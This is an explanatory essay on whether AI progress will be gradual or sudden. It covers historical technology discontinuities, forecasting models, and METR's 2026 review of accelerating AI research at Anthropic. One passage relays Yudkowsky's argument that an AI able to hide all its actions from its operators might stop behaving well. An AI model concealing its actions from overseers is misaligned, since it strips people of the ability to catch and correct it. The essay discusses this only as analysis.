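Christiano's reply is more convincing for abilities that developers measure and try to improve than for those they ignore. OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict English, so nobody had optimized its Dutch, roughly as evolution had not optimized chimpanzees for engineering. The model's Dutch improved abruptly as soon as somebody worked on it.

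Another reply is that the human advantage may belong more to groups than to individuals. AI Impacts suggests that innovations such as language could have made groups of people vastly more intelligent without doing the same for each person. Language lets people pass on their inventions, so each generation starts with more knowledge than any of its members could have worked out alone.

If language sped up human progress by letting people inherit knowledge, AI may already have received much of that benefit, because language models learn from text that people have written over centuries. A later jump could still come from letting many AI systems share what they learn, but the human case would be weaker evidence about what happens when a single system improves.

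The reply depends on what language is for. "How Could Language Have Evolved?" argues that language is not the same thing as communication. If language was mainly a new way of thinking, it would have made individuals more capable even before they used it much to communicate. AI Impacts treats the balance between individual and group ability as an open question, and the answer could change its view.

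### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts also looked for evidence outside biology in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020). Researchers collected inventions that might have caused sudden progress, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin. For each one they chose a measure with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day. They then calculated how many years ahead of the previous trend each advance arrived.

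The researchers counted anything over ten years as a substantial discontinuity and anything over a hundred as a large one. They called a discontinuity robust if they judged the earlier trend clear enough to make the departure from it convincing.

| Size of the discontinuity | Number found | Trends with at least one, out of 38 |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| More than 10 years, robust | 20 | 16 |
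| More than 100 years | 39 | 15 |
| More than 100 years, robust | 14 | 12 |

The 14 large and robust cases came from only ten events, because one invention can cause a discontinuity in several trends. The events were the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, a German long-range gun from the First World War, the first intercontinental missile and a high-temperature superconductor.

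About a third of the trends therefore contained a large, robust discontinuity. That is too high as an estimate for technology in general, because the researchers had picked trends that seemed likely to contain one. A separate survey, *a prior for technological discontinuities*, classified 12 of 50 technologies as having had a "big" discontinuity. Its author supposed that perhaps a third of those would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard, or 4 of the 50 (8%).

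The risk in any given year is much lower. Large, robust discontinuities occurred at an average rate of 0.1% per trend per year, or about a 2% chance over 20 years. This may be too low for modern technology, because most of the discontinuities came after 1800 and some of the records cover thousands of years. Big jumps still supplied 14% of all the progress in an average trend.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, concluded that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not that common. She also noticed that they often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Of the 15 trends that sped up or slowed down sharply, 14 did so at the same time as a jump. She described this as a quick observation that needed checking, but if it holds, a jump is a reason to expect more fast progress instead of a return to the old trend.

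Only two of the trends, chess programs and image recognition, involved AI. Neither had a discontinuity of more than ten years, and for image recognition that includes 2012, when the neural network AlexNet won a well-known image-labelling contest. But two trends are a very small sample, and the image contest had only two years of earlier results to extrapolate from.

The size of a jump also depends heavily on the measure. For a 140-character message, the first transatlantic telegraph cable was a leap of about 2,000 years of progress. But the cable was so slow that a ship would have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. Grace found that features that are good to have but not the main point of a product were more prone to jumps than overall performance. Product features, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities per trend, while all other measures averaged 0.7.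 This gives Christiano's view some support, since people presumably put more effort into what they care about most.

### Progress that waits behind a threshold

Several of the ten events look very much like the arrival of a missing part. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane flew at about 30 miles per hour, close to the record average speed of an ocean liner in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But it could fly only a few hundred feet, and the crossing required about 1,600 miles.

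Planes kept getting faster over the next 16 years, but this did not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic. When a plane finally had enough range, in 1919, it crossed at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped by the equivalent of more than three centuries of earlier progress, although both the speed and the range of planes may have improved quite steadily.

Missiles show that such a jump can be predictable. An unpowered projectile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, many times the speed of any plane in the 1950s. Rocket speeds were rising faster than plane speeds. Grace points out that anyone who plotted the two trends could have seen that weapons would cross the ocean far faster as soon as rockets could make the trip.

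Nuclear weapons involve a threshold of another kind, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from half to twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. They also depended on newly discovered physics and an enormous project, so the threshold was not the only reason for the jump.

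### Whether a slightly worse version comes first

Christiano's general argument for gradual progress, which does not depend on evolution, is that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build it first. A slightly worse version of an extremely capable AI would still affect the world almost as much. Very powerful AI should therefore transform the economy before an even more powerful kind arrives.

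He turned this into a prediction that world economic output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even his "slow" transition would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. He has put the chance that this prediction fails at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme outcome that Yudkowsky expects at perhaps 10–20%.

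Yudkowsky's main objection is that a precursor can be close in technology and still far behind in effect. An AI built on 19 of the 20 necessary insights need not have 95% of the ability. He gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. It contained little that was new compared with what it inherited from earlier AI, yet it broke the trend in playing strength. He also points to the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it became critical, it was almost critical, but nobody could have got much power out of it.

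He adds that an AI's circumstances can have thresholds even if its ability improves gradually. An AI that could hide 95% of its actions from its operators would have good reason to behave well, because they would probably catch it if it misbehaved. A slightly more capable AI that could hide everything might act very differently. Regulation could have a similar effect on the economy. Designing a vaccine with AI in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes months.

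For these reasons he expected the economy to keep growing at roughly its usual rate until superhuman AI abruptly ended human history. He also thinks an AI that helps design its successors could improve much faster than its precursors, and that human technology offers no good precedent for this.

In a further 2021 discussion, Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky returned to AlphaGo. Christiano thought Yudkowsky was overestimating the size of the jump, and asked whether neural networks had produced a visible break in the graph of chess programs' strength. The AI Impacts record of chess ratings, which runs to 2018, supports his view, because its largest departure from the trend was equal to only about four years of progress. But AI Impacts did not study Go, where the break is supposed to have occurred.

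Some of Yudkowsky's other examples are weaker. He asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of the ideas behind Amazon and a tenth of its market value. In markets where one company wins most of the customers, a slightly worse rival can end up with almost nothing, so a large gap in success is poor evidence of a large gap in ability. But the Wright brothers' plane shows he is right to distinguish a technology from its effects, because planes improved steadily for years without affecting the transatlantic record.

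Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the two men's 2021 disagreement to 2008, when Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson expected an AI revolution to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial ones.

The disagreement remained unsettled in 2026. Christiano's prediction has neither succeeded nor failed, because world output has not doubled in four years, let alone in one. Yudkowsky still argued in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book with Nate Soares, that superhuman AI built with current methods would be fatal. Grace's published view is closer to Christiano's. In *Will AI see sudden progress?* (2018), she wrote that she did not yet find any of the arguments for a jump that compelling, but was probably missing something. Her 2020 findings made her think jumps were somewhat more common, and AI Impacts calls the question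 open.

### Paying for a valuable threshold

The value of AI systems might jump even if their ability rises smoothly. "Missing gear for intelligence" describes a hypothetical case in which AI systems are useless for AI research at an IQ of 30 but helpful at 35, because they can then automate one particular part of the work. The first team to reach 35 could then extend its lead over the others.

AI Impacts replies that people put more effort into reaching a threshold when crossing it is valuable. Suppose that guns fire bullets at 100 metres per second, and that a gun would be a hundred times as useful if its bullets reached 500. Manufacturers could charge up to a hundred times as much for such a gun, so they would build it early, even if it cost nearly a hundred times as much to make. Bullet speed would jump, but value for money would hardly change, because the cost would have risen almost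 as much as the usefulness.

Nuclear weapons fit this argument fairly well. They increased explosive power per weight by as much as about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate, but AI Impacts found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar. The project that developed them cost about $23 billion in 2018 prices. However, the group's cost estimates are very uncertain, and it describes the general argument as theoretical.

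The argument also assumes that manufacturers know where the threshold is and roughly how to reach it, which "Missing gear for intelligence" questions in a note. If nobody knows that guns become much more useful at 500 metres per second, nobody will pay extra to reach that speed. Someone might then cross the threshold by accident, at an ordinary price, and the value for money would jump as well.

### When the case for gradual change is weak

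Christiano's argument and the threshold argument both assume that people will try to obtain the missing part before it becomes decisive, but sometimes nobody does. For example, the German gun sent shells about 25 miles up, when the previous record was around one mile. Grace suggests this may have been possible for some time, but that no army wanted such an inaccurate weapon until Germany decided to frighten the people of Paris.

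People can also have good reasons to look elsewhere. Physicists thought the leading theory of superconductors ruled out any that worked above about 30 kelvins. In 1986 researchers found one that worked at around that temperature, and it was a ceramic, which nobody had expected. Researchers then knew where to look, and a related ceramic passed 90 kelvins the next year. By 1988 the record was about 125.

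A component that needs few resources is a problem for the argument about thresholds, because the resources it uses cannot cancel out the gain. For example, two memory settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and also cut the number of tokens it used. However, people will usually add such a component early if they know it is valuable, so a late jump depends on their not having thought of it or not having tested it.

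The jump will also be small unless the other parts have improved in the meantime, which is more likely if they were useful for something else. Planes, for example, became faster because people wanted speed for quicker trips and for war.

These conditions make a large late jump less likely where AI companies already compete hardest. Many teams are trying to improve AI's ability to program, for example, and their tests would probably reveal a useful partial solution. A jump is more plausible when few people measure an ability, or when a part has no visible value until the rest of the system is strong. Developers have less reason to look for such a part, and they may already have built most of the system it depends on.

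## Forecasting when a component may be missing

A forecaster who extends a trend line assumes that gains will continue at about the same rate. That assumption fails if developers are about to supply a component that every earlier system lacked, because data from those systems don't show how much the component will add.

### Steady growth with random jumps

A simple model shows how large the error can be. Measure capability in months of ordinary progress, so that it normally rises by 12 a year, and let jumps come on top of that:

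C(t) = C(0) + g t + J₁ + J₂ + … + J_N

Here *t* is the time in years, *g* is the steady growth per year, *N* is the number of jumps so far, and each *J* is the size of one jump. If jumps arrive independently, at an average of λ a year, the Poisson formula gives the probability of exactly *n* jumps in *t* years:

P(n) = e^(−λt) (λt)ⁿ / n!

If jumps worth six months of progress arrive once every two years on average (λ = 0.5 per year), a one-year period will contain no jump 61% of the time, one jump 30% of the time, and two or more 9% of the time. A forecaster who extends only the steady growth will be right 61% of the time and will underestimate progress by at least six months the other 39%.

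A forecast that adds the average effect of jumps, three months a year, would be right on average but wrong every year. It would be three months too high in years without a jump and at least three months too low in years with one. A set of probabilities describes this situation better than any single number.

Luck partly cancels out over longer periods. The typical error from jumps (one standard deviation) is about 28% of expected progress for a one-year forecast and 14% for a four-year forecast.

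A trend fitted to past data already includes some kinds of jump. Each kind in this table adds about three months of progress a year on average:

| Size of each jump | Average frequency | Chance that a five-year record contains none | Chance of at least one in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a week of progress | 12 a year | almost 0% | almost 100% |
| Six months | once in 2 years | 8% | 39% |
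| Five years | once in 20 years | 78% | 5% |

A five-year record will contain dozens of the jumps worth a week of progress. These already make the fitted line steeper, so a forecaster who adds a separate allowance for them counts them twice. But most five-year records contain none of the largest jumps. The fitted line then rises by 12 months a year instead of the true average of 15, and when a large jump comes, the forecast is suddenly five years too low.

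A record without jumps is also fairly weak evidence that they are rare. Even if jumps came every 20 months on average, a five-year record would contain none 5% of the time. AI Impacts' historical rate for very large jumps, 0.1% per trend per year, is a possible starting point, but nearly all the trends it is based on come from technologies other than AI.

The model treats the size of a jump as independent of everything else, but when success rates multiply, supplying a missing part improves performance more if the other parts are better. A forecaster who has reason to think a particular part is missing should therefore base the estimated jump on how good the rest of the system has become, rather than on the average size of past jumps.

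### Measuring an addition in training compute

Comparing additions is difficult when each one improves a different test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG). It is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement:

CEG = C′ / C

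*C* is the compute used to train a model that then receives the addition. *C′* is the compute needed to train a model that performs equally well without it.

One example from Davidson and colleagues is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion weights that its developers trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools. It did better than the 175-billion-weight GPT-3 on tests of facts, mathematics and questions about dates. Davidson and colleagues estimate that GPT-3 took 20 times as much compute to train, so on those tests the tools helped as much as increasing training compute more than 20-fold. Learning to use them took only about 0.1% as much compute as Toolformer's original training.

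The gain is "more than 20" because the comparison gives only a lower bound. Toolformer beat GPT-3, but nobody had trained a model of exactly the right size to tie with it. Most of the paper's other estimates are lower bounds too:

| Addition | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A few solved examples in the prompt | over 26 on one set of language tests, lower on others | 5 to 50 times |
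| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | over 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| A web browser | over 13 on one question-answering test | unchanged |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | over 26 on one mathematics test | 200 times |
| Instruction tuning and human feedback (InstructGPT) | over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | unchanged |

The InstructGPT row shows why a large gain on one test may not mean a large gain overall. Extra training compute tends to help with many tasks, while most additions help with a few. Davidson and colleagues took their data from other researchers' papers instead of running experiments, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate.

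Forecasters can convert a CEG into months of compute growth. If developers quadrupled training compute every year, a CEG of 5 would equal about 14 months of growth, and a CEG of 20 about 26 months. This conversion holds only for the tasks that the addition helps with.

The estimates are now mainly of historical interest, because they describe systems from 2023 and earlier and developers have since built several of the additions into their models. A reasoning model already works step by step, for example, so asking it to do so should bring much less than a ninefold gain. Forecasters need to estimate the value of the parts that current systems still lack, and past gains are only a rough guide to that.

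It also isn't clear how gains combine. If two additions helped independently, their gains would multiply, so gains of 5 and 20 would make 100. On two mathematics tests, training a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of more than 67, and adding a vote among many answers brought the combined gain to more than 2,000. Davidson and colleagues left open how large such combined gains can become.

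The ARC-AGI-3 results suggest that no general rule will predict the combined gain from two improvements. Extra reasoning effort made up for some of GPT-6 Astra's missing memory, so multiplying the gains from effort and memory would overstate the total. A simulator depends on memory, so adding the gains from each alone would understate the effect of having both.

### Testing for abilities that later additions could bring out

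These gains make it harder to test whether a model is safe to release, because people can add components after the test. Adding them is often cheap enough for many groups to try. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers keep a *safety buffer* by introducing protective measures at a capability level below the one known to be dangerous.

The compute-equivalent gain gives a rough way to set the buffer. Suppose models become dangerous in some field when their training compute reaches *D*, and later additions could help in that field as much as multiplying training compute by *G*. The measures should then start at *D*/*G*, which is a fifth of the dangerous amount of compute if *G* is 5 and a twentieth if *G* is 20.

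A wide buffer burdens many harmless models, while a narrow one can fail when somebody finds a better addition. Gains measured on today's models may also underestimate the gains in future models, since step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more. Evaluators can partly avoid these problems by supplying every component they know of, including tools, memory and fine-tuning, before they test, so that the buffer only has to cover components nobody has thought of yet.

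Fine-tuning can also give advance warning. In 2024, Snell, Wallace and colleagues tried this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They started with models that did no better than chance at a task when given a few examples in the prompt, and asked whether larger models would succeed. Their method had three steps:

1. They fine-tuned models of different strengths on the task, using different amounts of training data.
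2. They recorded how strong a model had to be before its score rose above chance. Fine-tuned models reached this point at a lower strength than models that were only prompted.
3. They fitted a curve to show how this point moved as the amount of data changed, and extrapolated it to the case of prompting alone.

They tested the method on four sets of questions: MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) and CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatical). Using only small models, they could sometimes correctly predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. If training compute quadrupled every year, this would give about a year's warning.

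The product model helps explain why this can work, because improving the weakest part of a weak system can raise its score from almost nothing to a level a test can detect. Fine-tuning may raise a weak model's score in the same way.

However, larger models could already do all four tasks, so the researchers knew there was something to predict. The method also requires somebody to name the task and collect training examples for it. It can only predict the effects of additions that resemble fine-tuning, so it could not have shown what a text-only model could do with a camera, or what GPT-5.6 Sol could do once its harness stopped deleting its plans.

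### Whether reasoning models raised the level or the slope

After a jump, a forecaster has to decide whether progress will return to its old pace. A new component can raise the level of capability once, or it can also make later progress faster. The lead over the old trend at time *t*, after a change at time τ, is

lead(t) = J + d (t − τ)

Here *J* is the one-off jump, and *d* is the extra growth per year. A six-month jump with no extra growth gives a constant six-month lead. Doubling the growth rate with no jump gives a six-month lead after half a year and a 24-month lead after two years. The two cases have the same score at the half-year point, so distinguishing them requires scores from before or after it.

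Reasoning models provided a test of this. In December 2024, ARC Prize reported that an early version of OpenAI's o3 had scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an older set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used far more computation. GPT-4o, which lacked reasoning training, had scored 5%. ARC Prize noted that OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on part of the public puzzle set, which may have raised its scores.

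The result clearly shows a higher level of capability, but it can't show much about how fast later models improve, because a score of 87.5% leaves them only 12.5 points to gain. Measuring that rate requires a scale with more room above this score.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used four such scales. One was the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests. Another was the time horizon from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The other two were an index of mathematics tests and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks.

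The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each scale, from a straight line to one that becomes infinite at a finite date. To see which forecast best, they hid the later data, fitted each curve to the rest and compared its predictions with the next six months of results. They then revealed one more data point and repeated the process.

On three of the four scales, the best forecasts came from separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. This fits Grace's observation that jumps in older technologies often came with a lasting change in pace. Several other accelerating curves forecast almost as well, so Epoch AI could not give a precise growth rate.

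The fourth scale, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers had not focused on in recent training. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect. The three scales that showed acceleration mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check answers, and progress may have been slower elsewhere.

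Fitting two lines can reveal a change of slope fairly soon after it happens but cannot predict one, because the second line needs scores from at least two reasoning models. The estimated date of the change can also be misleading. An earlier Epoch analysis found that the best ECI score had risen about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. OpenAI did not release o1-preview, its first reasoning model, until about five months later, so the fitted date is probably not the date of the cause.

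It is also hard to tell which component changed the slope, because developers began to use more reinforcement learning, more computation per answer and long written reasoning at about the same time. Reinforcement learning gave them a stage of training that they could expand quickly from a small base. If that explains the faster progress, the pace may not last. Expanding a stage tenfold has little effect on the total cost when the stage uses 1% of the training budget, but a large effect when it uses half.

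### Claude Mythos and METR's report on Anthropic

The same question arose over Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in early 2026. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving itself), the blogger thezvi accepts that the public models are consistent with a modest interpretation, in which Mythos was a single step and progress before and after it continued at the usual rate.

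A component that improves the process of building AI should change the slope, which is a theoretical reason to take the other reading seriously. An AI system that helps with research can speed up work on all its successors, and they may help more than it did. A new vocabulary improves the model that receives it but does little for the next one.

Anthropic let METR examine its internal data to find out whether this was happening. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for 11 weeks, from August to October, and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

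METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that this index includes more programming and more tasks in which a model acts on its own, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth before then:

| Estimate | Growth rate compared with before |
|---|---|
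| Anthropic's earlier published figure | 1.7 times |
| METR, with newer unreleased models included | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, with other companies' models included | 1.4 times |
| METR, using different methods of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, but said it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. At 1.9 times the old rate, the company would have made nearly as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

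The unreleased models matter most for distinguishing a step from a change in slope. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October 2026. Their scores are evidence against a single step at Mythos, since an isolated step would not raise the growth rate of later models. In thezvi's view the scores rule it out, but they come from only a few models at one company, measured over a few months on that company's own index.

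The lower figure of 1.4 is a reason for caution. Bot Mutiny lists two explanations that METR considered: Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later acceleration, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that METR thought progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. A company catching up from behind will show a steeper slope even if the frontier is moving no faster.

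### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that the use of AI in research caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and that other causes contributed substantially in late 2025. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) calls the 80% figure tentative but still considers the central finding significant.

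Staff gave much higher figures for their own work. In informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people had given them with little thought, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

A calculation shows how the two figures could be consistent. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take about half as long, and the unchanged part would take up most of that time. If AI later did that part 12 times as fast too, overall progress would go from about twice to 12 times the original speed. The pace of research could therefore jump when the last slow part improves, just as the performance of a single system can.

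Real research is less simple, because experiments need computers as well as people. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who summarised METR as finding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident about this, and its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment.

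Outsiders cannot check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish accepted that this made the work harder to check, but said that publishing what drove the speed-up would give others a roadmap. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment for the strongest evidence on whether the rate of progress has changed. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

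A safety margin gives people time to act only if they notice when a model has reached it, and a second document from the same day shows how hard this is in practice. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public version of the risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

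### Two responses to the report

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that METR's figures imply a speed-up of 1.7 times from AI alone. (An acceleration of 1.9 times means 0.9 of extra speed, and AI's 80% share of that is about 0.7.) In forecasts they had published less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026.

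They now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean roughly AI that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had the shortest timeline in the group, gave this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

The new date comes from several methods. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives the middle or end of 2027, even if research does not speed up further. Extending employees' estimates of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group also kept only the runs of its old model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of only 1.2 times in May 2026 moved the predicted date later.

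The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of them depend on Anthropic's data. The February date is also questionable because it comes from a model that gave the observed speed-up a chance of less than 4%. That model may have the wrong structure, and the few runs that matched the speed-up may not be a good guide to what comes next. Lifland and colleagues investigated why their model had failed but reached no strong conclusion.

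Naam argues in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that benchmarks are a poor guide to the work AI is supposed to take over. He used data OpenAI and Google published about tasks inside their own companies. At a success rate of 80%, the models could complete tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Projections based on the ECI and METR's time horizons gave tasks 41 and 33 times as long.

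Part of the gap comes from how people measure task length. METR's times are how long a generally skilled programmer would take, and an expert who knows the project may be up to ten times faster. That could account for much of the gap, but the projections would still be more than three times too high.

A 33-fold gap between projected and real-world task lengths is about five doublings. If real-world task lengths also doubled every four months, the models would reach the projected length only about 20 months late. More important for a forecast, Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world task length grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the forecasts predicted, so the gap was widening.

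If that continues, adding a fixed delay will not correct the forecasts. But METR's study covers only a few months at one company, Anthropic. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. The other finding uses data from OpenAI and Google, so both could be correct.

Naam also disputes the cause of the acceleration. He argues that much of Anthropic's public improvement came from catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. This conflicts with METR's estimate of 80%, though perhaps less than it seems. The finding METR is confident in concerns training compute, and a company can also spend more on experiments, staff and running its AI assistants.

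### What the readings predict

If METR's estimate of 1.9 is right, Anthropic was about 11 months ahead of its old trend in October 2026. The readings differ in what they predict for the following year:

| Reading | Progress from October 2026 to October 2027, in months at the old rate | Lead over the old trend at the end |
|---|---|---|
| A single step, after which the old slope returns | 12 | 11 months |
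| A lasting change of slope | 23 | 22 months |
| AI research that keeps speeding itself up | more than 23 | more than 22 months |

After six months, the first two readings will differ by only about five months of progress. One unusually good or bad model could hide that difference, so a forecaster would need scores from several releases. Scores from other companies' models would also help, because catching up can explain a steeper slope at Anthropic but not at the company that was already in the lead.

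Benchmarks alone cannot show whether the third reading is correct. If AI is taking over research, the length of the tasks it completes inside these companies should also start to grow quickly. If Naam is right, benchmark scores will keep rising while that length grows slowly. Lifland and colleagues predict a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. This is the easiest of the predictions to prove wrong, although a deliberate slowdown could prevent a fair test.
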